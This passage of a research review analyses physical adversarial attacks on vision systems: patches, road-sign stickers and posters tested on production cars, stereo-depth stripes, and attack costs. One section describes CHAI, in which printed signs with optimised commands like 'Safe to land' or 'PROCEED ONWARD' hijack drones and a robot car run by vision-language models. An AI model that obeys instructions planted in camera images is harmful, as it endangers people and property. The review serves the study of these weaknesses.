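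The envelopes in driving scenes were lopsided. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, and the anchor view did not face the sign head-on. Moving the camera one way could therefore make the sign more oblique or push it towards the edge of the image, while moving it the other way did not. A single range such as "up to 30 degrees" would hide this difference.

The two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, were tested from the same camera positions, but the patch worked from a different set of positions on each. A map of where a patch works against one detector is therefore a poor guide to another. Yuan and Zhang suggest that YOLOv8 depends more on local texture and RT-DETR more on the whole object and its surroundings, but they didn't test this.

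The driving results are less certain than the object results, because the physical check included no detectors and no signs seen from a moving car. Yuan and Zhang give camera distances as multiples of the anchor distance, not in metres. But *AdvScene* overestimated success beyond 3 metres in the physical check, and car cameras capture most roadside signs from much farther away than that.

### Which measures widened the envelope

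Yuan and Zhang also compared several ways of making a patch, using targeted attacks on the object scenes. They varied the strength of EOT as follows:

| EOT setting | Views per step | Colour, brightness and contrast | Rotation | Shift | Scale | Resulting envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anchor view only | – | – | – | – | Almost no persistence |
| Weak | 4 | 0.95–1.05 | Up to 5° | Up to 3 pixels | 0.95–1.05 | Slightly wider |
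| Strong | 8 | 0.75–1.25 | Up to 20° | Up to 12 pixels | 0.7–1.25 | Much wider |
| Very strong | 16 | 0.65–1.35 | Up to 30° | Up to 18 pixels | 0.6–1.4 | Similar to strong |

The settings with larger changes also use more views, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of the two. Still, the very strong setting used twice as many views per step as the strong one and gained little.

EOT may matter less when the attacker optimises the patch on more varied pictures. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) compared printed patches optimised on a large collection of photographs, with and without random image changes. The changes improved the attack as measured by average precision, but helped less when the researchers counted successes. Such a collection already shows people at many sizes and in many poses, whereas Yuan and Zhang optimised their patches on only one picture.

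Yuan and Zhang then tested parts of EOT separately. Patches made with only geometric changes (cropping, perspective, rotation, shifting and scaling) worked over nearly the same range of angles as patches made with full EOT, but over a narrower range of distances. Patches made with only blur, noise and compression had almost no success in most views, and neither did patches made with only camera effects, which in this test meant reduced resolution and rounding to 8-bit colour.

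The camera result seems to conflict with that of Wei and colleagues, whose patches did much better on real cameras after being optimised against a simulated image processor. But their processor also altered colour and tone, they kept the usual geometric changes, and their gain came from searching for the worst settings rather than using random ones. Hingun and colleagues also found that random colour changes and noise during optimisation made no clear difference to their attack.

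The rendered scenes also didn't include changes in lighting, shadows, weather, motion blur, reflections from the patch, printing flaws or the processing of a particular sensor, so training a patch to withstand those conditions wouldn't help it in these images. Yuan and Zhang mainly varied geometry, so it is not surprising that geometric training helped most. The experiment is good evidence that other kinds of training can't replace geometric training, but weak evidence that those other kinds are useless outdoors.

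The same problem affects the non-printability score. Yuan and Zhang tried weights of 0, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, and the envelopes barely changed. Because they rendered these patches instead of printing them, even an unprintable colour appeared much as the optimiser had chosen it. The result suggests that restricting the colours does little to weaken the attack, but it can't show how much the restriction helps when patches are printed. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), by contrast, attributes the failure of its printed patches to the colour restriction, after they never raised a detector's confidence in a false stop sign to 0.5. The printing could equally have caused that failure.

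Stronger smoothness penalties brought small gains near the anchor distance and viewing angle but left the envelope's overall shape much the same. Smoothing seems to matter more once the patch is a physical object. *CBA* (2023) physically tested patches for hiding aircraft from an overhead detector, comparing five smoothness weights from 0 to 150 on 18 scaled-down targets. It concluded that too little smoothing could make the attack much less effective in the physical test, while too much left the pattern too simple to work, and it settled on a weight of 1.5.

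## Road-sign attacks tested on commercial driving systems

An attacker can't inspect the sign-recognition model in a production car, and the car's software may combine many frames before displaying a sign to the driver or braking. When Eykholt and colleagues released their stop-sign stickers, they warned that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars", according to Fleet Management Weekly's *Researchers Show Simple Stickers Trick Self Driving Cars* (2017). *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack on a commercial system, using altered speed limit signs in real driving.

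Many attacks have still been tested only on research models. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, reports testing edge patches for road signs on four recognition models, using A4 prints much smaller than real signs.

### Two successes in thirty combinations

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four production car models. They couldn't inspect the cars' own recognition models, so they used two stand-in models to make the attack patterns. The cars had five sign-recognition functions between them, giving 30 combinations of attack, stand-in model and function.

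Two of the 30 worked, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. That is a success rate of 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

The published figure comes from research models, and papers like these usually count results per image or video frame. The car tests used unknown models and counted results per drive past a sign. An attack can therefore do worse on a car because the pattern doesn't transfer to the car's model, because the car combines frames, or both.

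Each combination also got only three runs, at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop. An attack that fails three times out of three could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result. The low speed also gave the car far more chances to recognise a sign that an attacker was trying to hide than it would have in normal traffic. At 30 frames per second, a car covering 30 metres records about 400 frames at 5 mph, compared with 80 at 25 mph.

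UC Irvine (2025) announced that the study showed sticker attacks on "autonomously driven vehicles" are cheap and easy. That description fits one function of one car, but the attacks failed in the other 28 combinations. The researchers disclosed their findings to the manufacturers, but their paper doesn't describe any replies.

### Why a hidden sign has to stay hidden

Three of the four car models used what Wang, Xie and colleagues call spatial memorisation. Once the system has recognised a sign, it keeps it in memory even if later frames no longer show it.

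This makes hiding a sign much harder, because the pattern has to work from the moment the system could first recognise the sign until the car no longer has time to react. If the pattern fails briefly at 25 metres, hiding the sign perfectly from 20 metres onwards doesn't help. The same design makes attacks with a false sign easier, because the system may need to recognise it only once.

But memorisation can't fully explain the low success rate. The vulnerable car had it, and the one car without it resisted every attack, probably because those patterns didn't transfer to its model.

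The paper uses separate formulas to score hiding and appearing attacks. A simplified version shows the difference. If a drive contains n frames, the attack works in each with probability p, and the frames are independent, then:

- probability of hiding a sign throughout the drive: pⁿ
- probability of showing a false sign at least once: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The black and white stickers fooled a research classifier in 84.8% of drive-by frames. At that rate, they would fool it in all of 30 independent frames only 0.7% of the time (0.848³⁰). To fool it in every frame on half of such drives, they would have to work in 97.7% of frames. A false sign that works in only 5% of frames would work at least once in 79% of drives.

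Consecutive frames in a real drive aren't independent, because a car at 25 mph moves only 37 cm between frames at 30 frames per second, and the sign appears at nearly the same size and in the same light. Successes and failures therefore tend to come in runs. If the 30 frames behaved like three independent blocks of ten, with each block succeeding or failing as a whole, the stickers would work in every frame on 61% of drives. If all 30 frames succeeded or failed together, the figure would be 84.8%.

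The calculation also assumes that one correct frame is enough. Some systems start tracking an object only after detecting it in several consecutive frames. If a car needed four in a row and frames were independent, it would get such a run in about 1.2% of drives, and the stickers would succeed in almost 99%. Because real detections cluster, the car would probably confirm the sign more often. The 0.7% therefore illustrates how a high success rate per frame can become a low one per drive, but it isn't an estimate for any particular car.

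### What it took to make a simulated car run a stop sign

In the 2023 simulation study, several of the same researchers had already found that existing attacks didn't make a car run a stop sign at 25 to 35 mph. Wang and colleagues measured this in three steps:

1. They filmed printed stop signs with a phone from 45 to 4 metres away, along the path a car would take. They divided the approach into nine distance bands and measured how often each detector found the sign in each band, using at least 400 frames per band.
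2. In a driving simulator, they deleted detections of the stop sign at random to match those rates. If an attack hid the real sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the simulated car lost 60% of its detections there.
3. They passed the remaining detections to tracking, planning and control software, and recorded whether the car crossed the stop line. Each test had ten runs.

The tracker explains much of the result. With the settings of Baidu Apollo, an open driving system, it starts tracking an object after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to brake. At 15 to 20 metres, YOLO v3 still detected the sign altered with Zhao and colleagues' pattern, one of the attacks tested, in 90.4% of frames. At that rate, the chance of six misses in a row would be about one in a million if the misses were independent.

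Deleting detections independently may make the attacks look weaker than they are. Real misses cluster, which makes six in a row more likely.

The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. A car travelling at 35 mph needs about 20 metres to stop if it decelerates at 6 m/s², but 36 metres at 3.4 m/s². With the gentler braking, the original pattern by Jia and colleagues made the car run the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open system. With the harder braking, the car never ran the sign with either system's settings. At 30 to 35 metres, YOLO v5 missed the sign in 96.1% of frames with the pattern and about half of frames without it. At 20 to 25 metres, it missed the patterned sign in only 11.8% of frames, so the pattern helped the attack only if the car had to decide early whether to stop.

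Wang and colleagues then made two changes to how the attacks sampled viewing conditions. The first concerned the size of the sign. Earlier attacks sampled sizes evenly within a range, but a car moving at constant speed records many more frames in which the sign is small. Because a sign's width in pixels, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, and frames are evenly spaced in distance, the share of frames at each size is proportional to

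1/s²

A sign therefore appears 40 pixels wide four times as often as it appears 80 pixels wide. Jia and colleagues made the sign less than 64 pixels wide in only 20% of their simulated views, but in an approach covering their whole range of sizes, it would be that small in about 92% of frames.

The second change was that the new attacks sampled only distances between the furthest point where the detector could find a clean sign and the point where the car had to start braking.

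The table shows the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line. It leaves out speeds at which the car sometimes ran the stop sign even without an attack.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | New sizes only | New distances only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
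| Jia and colleagues, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10%, with extra smoothing |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

The redesigned attacks did better partly because they excluded views that didn't affect the car's behaviour. In a separate simulated comparison on YOLO v2, a pattern optimised for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide hid the sign in 81.1% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. One optimised for 30 to 416 pixels hid the sign in only 1.0%, although it did far better within 5 metres. An attacker who knows when the car must start braking can ignore the close views.

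But that choice ties the pattern to a particular speed. At 25 mph, the braking point is closer to the sign, and the redesigned pattern for YOLO v5 hid the sign in only 4.3% of frames at 10 to 15 metres. A smoother version raised this to 42.1% but cut the rate at 20 to 25 metres from 93.4% to 23.8%. The 10% in the table therefore comes from a different pattern than the 80% and 100% below it.

The same two changes also made an adversarial T-shirt more effective. The simulated car hit the wearer in an average of 82% of runs, up from 47% with the original pattern.

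### Patterns for models the attacker has never seen

The redesigned stop signs were all made for known detectors. To attack a production car, an attacker usually has to develop the attack on a substitute, or surrogate, model and rely on it transferring to the car's system. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) explains that this approach is appealing because it doesn't require repeatedly querying the target.

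Attacks transfer most easily between similar models. *Beyond Crash* (2026) considers an attacker whose copy of a driving model differs from the victim's because of a software update. Patches made on one model scored 100% on one of the paper's measures of success against two versions of another, but all of these models used the same type of network, ResNet-34, to process images. A competitor's car may share nothing that specific with the model used to make the patches.

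The usual remedy is an ensemble, which means optimising one patch against several detectors at once:

minimise over p the sum of αₘLₘ(x, p)

Here Lₘ is the attack's loss on detector m, and αₘ is that detector's weight. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one detector does little to lower the loss on the others, so the optimiser should favour patterns that exploit weaknesses shared across detectors.

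Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised a patch called AdvAD against YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, then tried it on SSD, which they hadn't used. They also tested other ensembles. These are mean average precision scores on a standard set of photographs with the patches added by computer, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

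| Detectors used to make the patch | YOLO v5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain grey patch) | 58.9% | 47.0% | 56.9% |
| YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN (AdvAD) | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1% |
| YOLO v5 and SSD | 33.1% | 33.9% | 21.0% |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2% | 28.3% | 29.0% |
| All three | 22.9% | 29.4% | 30.7% |

AdvAD clearly transferred to SSD, where it lowered the score by 25 points more than the grey patch did. Including SSD in a two-detector ensemble with YOLO v5 lowered SSD's score by another 11 points. But the effect of adding a detector is hard to predict. YOLO v5 did worse against the patch made on Faster R-CNN and SSD than against the one made on YOLO v5 and SSD. Differences of a few points between ensembles are therefore weak evidence about which one is best.

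AdvAD also adjusts the weights during optimisation. With the formula above, its update rule reduces the weight most for the detector with the highest loss, the one the patch fools least. The worst-case methods used for viewing angles do the opposite. Zhu and colleagues intended the rule to stop detectors with large losses from dominating, but removing it raised the three scores by only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

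The researchers also printed the patches and photographed them indoors and outdoors. They describe the success rates as high but give pictures instead of numbers, and they didn't test a production car. The computer tests show that ensembles can help a patch transfer between research detectors, but not whether the patch could keep a sign hidden throughout a car's approach.

### False signs on two production cars

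A newer vehicle test had a much higher success rate, but it used fake signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) made posters that a car would read as road signs but people mostly wouldn't. Two of the researchers also worked on the four-car study, so the newer test isn't independent confirmation.

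The DiffSign method uses a text-to-image model instead of adjusting pixels directly. The attacker describes a sign but replaces a feature that people rely on, for instance by putting a painted ghost where the word "STOP" should be. The optimiser then adjusts the image model's inputs until YOLO v5 detects the target sign. A second loss keeps the picture close to the unusual part of the description, so that the word "STOP" doesn't reappear.

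The researchers drove two production cars from different brands past 60 cm posters on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either in front of the car or to the side. The posters were meant to be read as a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. After each run, the researchers moved the car away and made sure its memory had cleared. Over ten runs per scenario, the false sign appeared on the dashboard or central display 97% of the time.

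The rise from 7% to 97% in a year doesn't show that attacks on cars improved that much, because the cars and signs were different and a false sign benefits from memorisation. DiffSign posters also keep more of a real sign's appearance. When Ma and colleagues removed only the text from a simulated stop sign, the detector still reported a stop sign in 82% of images. Removing the shape, colour, text and pattern together lowered this to 54%. Broad shapes and colours survive distance and blur well, which may explain why the posters work on so many cameras and models, but the researchers say the reasons for the strong transfer remain poorly understood.

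The DiffSign posters transferred to other detectors far better than an older false stop sign by Zhao and colleagues. In simulated images, the older sign fooled YOLO v3, the detector it was made for, 98.6% of the time, but fooled seven others only 0.5% to 20.4% of the time. DiffSign, made on YOLO v5, fooled the seven other detectors 42.0% to 100% of the time. In a survey, only 21% of participants took the DiffSign images for real signs, but just 41% thought such images were likely to appear in daily life.

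A false sign also has to work from far enough away that the car has time to react. In a driving simulator, a DiffSign poster made the car stop in all ten runs, while the older false sign never did. Tests with a real camera suggest that the system recognised the older sign too late, which memorisation can't make up for. In those tests, YOLO v3 recognised the DiffSign poster from as far as 30 metres, but the older sign only from about 15.

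Light mattered for one of the two signs tested on research models. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night, while the false speed limit worked in at least 96.6% of frames in all conditions. Ma and colleagues argue that memorisation would raise the night-time figure to 100% over a whole drive, but they didn't test the production cars at night. In the daytime tests, an observer in the back seat recorded only what the car displayed, so the 97% doesn't measure how often either car would have braked.

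## Written instructions and stripes as coarse attacks

Two other recent studies used plain lettering and plain stripes, which are even coarser than the DiffSign posters. If these patterns keep working across distance, angle and light, robust attacks don't always require the kind of optimisation that produced the turtle or the stop-sign stickers.

### Signs that give orders

Some experimental drones and robots use a vision-language model to decide what to do next. Besides its prompt, the model reads any text in the camera images and may treat it as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano et al., 2025) exploits this with signs designed in two stages, using only the model's outputs.

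The first stage picks candidate commands. The attacker gives GPT-4 the robot's prompt, a summary of its task, the aim of the attack and a word limit, and asks for a short command. A program pastes the command into a set of training images in high-contrast colours and records how the target model responds. GPT-4 then gets the results and proposes a different command. The researchers stopped at ten commands to save queries.

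The second stage picks the wording and colours together. With ten phrases, a background colour and a letter colour, there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ combinations, so the attacker samples them:

1. Draw a batch of signs at random from all the combinations.
2. Paste each sign into the training images, and count how often the model gives the output the attacker wants.
3. Keep the best signs, and make similar ones more likely in the next batch.
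4. Repeat until the search reaches a set limit.

Like EOT, this method optimises one design to work on average over many images. But it adjusts only a phrase and six colour values, compared with almost 200,000 values in a decal of 256 by 256 cells, so it cannot produce fine texture.

### Success rates on screen and on paper

Burbano and colleagues tested the signs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with public weights. In the landing task, a drone had to choose the safer of two rooftops, and the sign was on the crowded one. In the tracking task, a drone was looking for a police car, and the sign labelled a civilian car as one. In the driving task, a system called DriveLM used six camera images to choose a car's next action.

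| Task | Images | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | Simulated, sign pasted in | 0% | 68.1% | 15.5% | 66.4% |
| Aerial tracking | Simulated, sign pasted in | 0% | 95.5% | 14.5% | 92.5% |
| Driving | Street photographs, sign pasted in | 6.2% | 81.8% | 29.4% | 54.7% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | Photographs of a printed sign | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
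| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | Photographs of a printed sign | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

A revised version of the paper gives 72.75% for landing and 92.00% for tracking on GPT-4o, with the driving result unchanged.

The first three rows involve no physical sign. In a separate landing test, the researchers attached a "Safe to land" sign to the dangerous roof in AirSim, a drone simulator, and let the model's choices steer the drone. It landed there in 92% of runs with the sign and in none without it. The drone's height and angle changed during each flight, but every run replayed the same flight path, so the 92% figure applies only to a narrow set of views.

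For the last two rows, the researchers put a second robot in front of a small robotic car, so that the correct command was to stop. They printed signs on paper and photographed the scene under different lighting, with the obstacle and the sign in different positions. In one case, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the risk of a collision but still recommended moving forward, because a sign reading "PROCEED ONWARD" suggested that it was safe. The percentages are based on the models' commands for photographs, not on crashes.

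These tests lack an equivalent of the dummy patch used in careful patch tests. For the comparison without an attack, the researchers removed the sign and whatever held it, so the baseline doesn't show what effect a blank board or a sign with irrelevant words would have. GPT-4o's explanations make it likely that the words mattered, but don't show how much of each rate comes from them.

The evidence that the same sign works across scenes is stronger. On landing images from other simulated cities, the sign still succeeded 71.4% of the time against GPT-4o and 52.2% against InternVL. When Burbano and colleagues instead optimised a separate sign for each training image, success against GPT-4o rose to 84.4% on those images but fell to 48.4% on new ones.

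### Why words might outlast texture

A letter is already a coarse pattern. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a letter 20 cm tall with strokes 4 cm wide is 20 pixels tall at 10 metres, and its strokes are 4 pixels wide. Detail a few millimetres across is lost at that distance.

Lettering also tolerates changes of view because vision-language models learn to read words in many sizes, typefaces and colours, often in poor photographs. An ordinary patch depends on a reaction that nobody trained the model to have, so the attacker has to make that reaction survive each change of view. A model that reads better may even be easier to attack with lettering. Burbano and colleagues suggest that better text recognition explains why their signs carried over to new images more reliably on GPT-4o than on InternVL.

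But words have a distance limit too. At 30 metres, the same letter is under 7 pixels tall and its strokes are little more than one pixel wide. The limit can be much shorter if software shrinks the image. Suppose it reduces a frame from 1,920 pixels to 448, and the model can only read letters at least 10 pixels tall. The letters would then have to be 64 cm tall to be legible at 15 metres, roughly the braking distance at 30 mph. A model that keeps more of the original resolution could read smaller ones.

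*CHAI* compares its attack with an ordinary optimised patch, but the comparison doesn't test this explanation. In the landing task, a patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40%. The researchers pasted in both patches digitally and tested them on a different model, LLaVA-v1.6. The result suggests that such patches were weak to begin with, not that they fade sooner than words.

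### The colours still matter

Legibility alone doesn't explain whether a written instruction works as an attack, because its colours also make a large difference. In the revised version of *CHAI*, optimising the colours raised success in the landing task from 25.5% to 72.75%. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, models often ignored simple text signs until the researchers had optimised colour and contrast.

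MotorBox's *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un’auto a guida autonoma. Ecco come* reports that yellow text on a green background worked particularly well. This suggests that a written command won't work everywhere a camera can read it, since printers, cameras and lamps all change colours. Under a lamp that gives off almost pure yellow light, for example, the yellow and green would differ only in brightness. The printed signs did work in good and poor indoor light, so GPT-4o evidently tolerates some change, but nobody has measured how much.

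MotorBox also says that the font mattered more than the language, but the experiments don't support a ranking because the optimiser never varied the font. The evidence on language is also limited to examples in which signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English made DriveLM turn left, without success rates for each language.

Burbano and colleagues imitated rain by applying a filter to images that already contained the sign. The attack's success rate against GPT-4o was 72% for landing, about the same as without the filter, and 80% for tracking. The filter can obscure the lettering, but it doesn't reproduce a wet, reflective sign or drops on the lens.

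The drone images came from randomly varied positions and camera angles, and the printed tests varied the light and the layout of the scene. In both cases, the researchers averaged over the views instead of reporting success by distance or angle. The results therefore suggest that the attacks keep working across a moderate range of conditions, but they don't show where the attacks stop working. The researchers also tested only two models, both released in 2024, and neither is the recognition system of a production car.

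### Stripes that match in the wrong place

A stereo camera estimates distance from two images taken side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, while a distant one hardly moves. Software finds the same point in both images and measures the shift between them, called the disparity D. The distance is then

Z = f·b / D

where f is the focal length in pixels and b is the gap between the lenses.

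The software finds the matching point by comparing small areas along the same row of the two images. This usually works because most areas look different from their neighbours. On a striped surface, an area in the left image looks like several areas in the right one. If the lenses are 12 cm apart, the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the surface is 10 metres away, the correct disparity is 12 pixels. With stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, disparities of 8 and 16 pixels match equally well, giving distances of 15 and 7.5 metres.

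An attacker can make a stereo system misjudge distance without a neural network's gradients. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns to control the distance that stereo systems report for real obstacles. Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error by accident, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*. Light alone can also cause false matches. In *DoubleStar* (2021), two light sources 9 metres from a stereo camera created glare in both images, and the software matched one source's glare with the other's, producing a false object nearby.

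### How the error changes with distance

Simple geometry explains why stripes might keep working as the camera moves. If the stripes repeat every w metres, they repeat every f·w/Z pixels in the image. A match that is wrong by k repeats gives a false distance of

Z′ = Z · b / (b + k·w)

The ratio of false to true distance doesn't depend on the true distance or the focal length. With lenses 12 cm apart and stripes that repeat every 4 cm, a stereo camera that matches the stripes one repeat off will place the surface at 75% or 150% of its true distance, whether it is 5 or 15 metres away. This holds only while the camera can separate the stripes. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the stripes repeat every two pixels at 20 metres and blur into grey beyond that.

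The size of the error depends on the spacing of the camera's lenses and on the viewing angle. With lenses 5 cm apart, the same stripes at 10 metres could appear to be at about 5.6 or 50 metres. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees, the stripes look half as wide, so the camera with lenses 12 cm apart would place the surface at roughly 8.6 or 12 metres.

The formula gives the possible errors, but not whether the software will choose one of them over the correct match. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness partly to the way cameras sample a scene in pixels. As a simplified example of how sampling could favour a wrong match, suppose the software tries only whole-pixel shifts, the correct disparity is 12.5 pixels and the stripes repeat every 4.5 pixels. Shifts of 12 and 13 are each half a pixel off, while the false matches at 8 and 17 fit exactly and score better.

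In this example, the surface is 9.6 metres away. Moving the camera back 40 cm, to 10 metres, removes the error because the correct disparity is then exactly 12 pixels and the software chooses the correct match. Real matching software is more complicated, but the example shows that stripes can create the same false candidate distances throughout an approach without causing a steady error. The spacing of a printed pattern is fixed, but a projector could change it as the distance changes.

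### What the stereo tests measured

Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks that estimate depth, a system that combines stereo with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer. An obstacle that appears 12 metres closer must be more than 12 metres away, so the attack can work beyond very short range. But these are the largest shifts rather than typical ones, and they don't show how often one fixed pattern would produce them.

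In the driving test, according to the University of Florida, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it appear closer than it was. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. In the CARLA simulator, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

At 40 km/h, a car travels about 5.6 metres in half a second, so an attack meant to cause false braking can succeed even if it lasts only very briefly, much as a false road sign may need to be recognised only once, and briefly. Making an obstacle seem further away is harder, because the error has to last until it is too late to brake. Like other projected attacks, this one depends on ambient light.

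These results are good evidence that many stereo systems have this weakness, but weaker evidence that an attack would keep working, because neither the maximum shifts nor the half-second attack shows how one fixed pattern performs as distance, angle and weather change.

Research on printed patches suggests that repeating a texture isn't always enough. Earlier attacks misled stereo networks in digital images by repeating an optimised texture, but *DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that these textures performed poorly as physical patches. Adding regular gaps between the repeats, which turned the pattern into stripes, made the patches much more effective. *DepthVanish* then optimised the stripes and the texture together, and the resulting patch also fooled an Intel RealSense camera in real conditions.

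This fits the idea that the stripes cause much of the attack's effect, but it doesn't show that plain stripes would have worked as well. The two studies' results don't directly conflict, because *DepthVanish* attacked the networks RAFT-Stereo and STTR, while the newer study attacked PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch.

Many digital attacks on stereo depth estimation alter the left and right images separately, which no printed object can do. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, criticise earlier attacks for this and for testing only static scenes. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, kept optimisation but built this physical constraint into it. Their renderer aligns the pattern with an object's real position and heading in both views, so the optimiser can account for changes in geometry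 that plain stripes are not optimised for.

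## What persistence costs across the cases

Plain stripes take almost no work to design, while a pattern optimised through a 3D renderer can take a great deal. Most other physical attacks are somewhere in between. Their requirements fall into five categories: computation, visible change, photographs or 3D models, queries to the target system, and fabrication with field testing. An attacker can often reduce one by increasing another.

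### Computation

A white-box attack that adjusts a pattern over 1,000 steps needs 1,000 gradient evaluations for one image and one model. If each step averages over 40 sampled views, it needs 40,000, and if the pattern must also work against three models, it needs 120,000. At an assumed 20 milliseconds per evaluation, these take 20 seconds, about 13 minutes and 40 minutes, respectively. Rendering the views takes additional time, although all three models can use the same 40,000 views.

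Large detectors are slower than that, but one graphics card can still be enough. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) describes patches made on a single RTX 2080 Ti, with up to 1,000 iterations on batches of 16 images. In *ColorFD* (2026), Guo, Qiu and colleagues used one RTX 4090 to design coloured squares that hide aircraft from overhead detectors. The patches in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) were made on a workstation with an RTX 4070.

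Averaging over more views soon brings diminishing returns. The error in an average of n independent samples shrinks as 1/√n, so going from 40 views per step to 160 quadruples the computation but only halves the error. Cutting the error to a tenth of its 40-view level takes 4,000 views.

Random batches often miss rare conditions. A condition with a probability of 1% appears 0.4 times on average in a batch of 40 views. It turns up about 400 times over 1,000 steps, but most batches don't include it. A batch would need 299 views to have a 95% chance of including it. Putting one view of the condition in every batch, at 0.4 of the normal weight, takes much less computation and keeps the average about right.

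Athalye and colleagues reduced the rendering needed for the turtle by reusing up to 80% of each batch. With batches of 40, a run of 1,000 steps could need as few as about 8,000 new poses instead of 40,000. It would still need 40,000 gradient evaluations, because the texture changes at every step. Reuse also reduces variety, since a condition that occurs in 1% of poses would appear in only about 80 different poses instead of 400.

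Their full experiment was much larger than a single attack, which needs only one object and one target label. They tried four values of the visibility penalty λ for each of 200 combinations of object and label. At 1,000 steps and 40 views per step, that would be 32 million gradient evaluations, or about a week at 20 milliseconds each.

Choosing a better place for the pattern can reduce the computation needed and make the attack work across more views. *GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) compares two white-box ways of altering road signs to work across 100 simulated views. The first optimised a square patch for 200 steps in each of five positions, which takes 5 × 200 × 100 = 100,000 passes through the model. The second started with the whole sign and repeatedly removed the areas that contributed least. It took about 40,000 passes on average and reached the target label in over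 80% of views for 84 of 90 pairs of signs, compared with four pairs for the square patch.

### Visible change

In the turtle study, the mean perturbation per pixel was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ for the flat images and 5.9 × 10⁻³ for the simulated 3D objects, about 105 times as much. This difference can't be attributed to working from every direction alone, because the ranges of size, brightness and background, the success rates and the method of setting λ also differed. The researchers used one fixed λ for the flat images, while for each object they kept the smallest of four values that still gave about 90% success in 100 new views. A smaller λ means a weaker penalty on visible change, so, taken literally, this rule favoured the more visible of the acceptable textures.

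Feng and colleagues made a closer comparison by attacking the same 90 pairs of signs with a digital black-box method, first without EOT and then with it. Adding EOT raised average success across simulated views from 1.5% to 80%, but the altered area grew from 24% of the image to 59%. The EOT version also failed on nine pairs, and it started from a picture of the target sign. Their own method reached 77.8% across all 1,806 possible pairs while altering only 16.6% of the image. Much of the extra visibility therefore came from an inefficient search and wasn't necessary for persistence.

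Pixel differences and area don't measure whether people will notice an attack. In the survey by Ma and colleagues, 63% of participants found one sign from an earlier image-generation attack realistic, but it contained the word "STOP", and 68% took it for a stop sign. It looked inconspicuous largely because people read it the same way the model did, whereas a false sign is meant to make the model see something people don't.

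### Photographs and 3D models

An attacker can sample views from photographs, as Eykholt and colleagues did for their stop sign. Athalye and colleagues objected that taking and preparing many photographs for every pattern may be expensive, or even infeasible for many objects. Their own method instead needs a 3D model, which they downloaded from websites. This is easy for a turtle or a taxi but may not be possible for an unusual object. Thys and colleagues used an existing collection of pedestrian photographs, so they needed neither new photographs nor a 3D model.

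If an object has no ready-made model, Gaussian splatting can build one from a few photographs. Lou and colleagues chose it over neural radiance fields, an earlier technique that renders slowly and uses a lot of memory. But standard Gaussian splatting lets the colour of each blob depend on the viewing direction, so the optimiser can give the car a different texture for each camera position, which no paint can reproduce. Lou and colleagues had this problem in an earlier version of their attack and fixed it by storing the surface's own colour separately from the lighting.

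Reconstruction saves far more work in testing a pattern than in making one. The main study in *AdvScene* used about 214,000 rendered images, while its physical check used about 2,100 photographs. According to *AdvScene*, photographing every patch, scene and attack variant would be infeasible. Some photographs are still needed to check the renders.

### Queries to a black-box system

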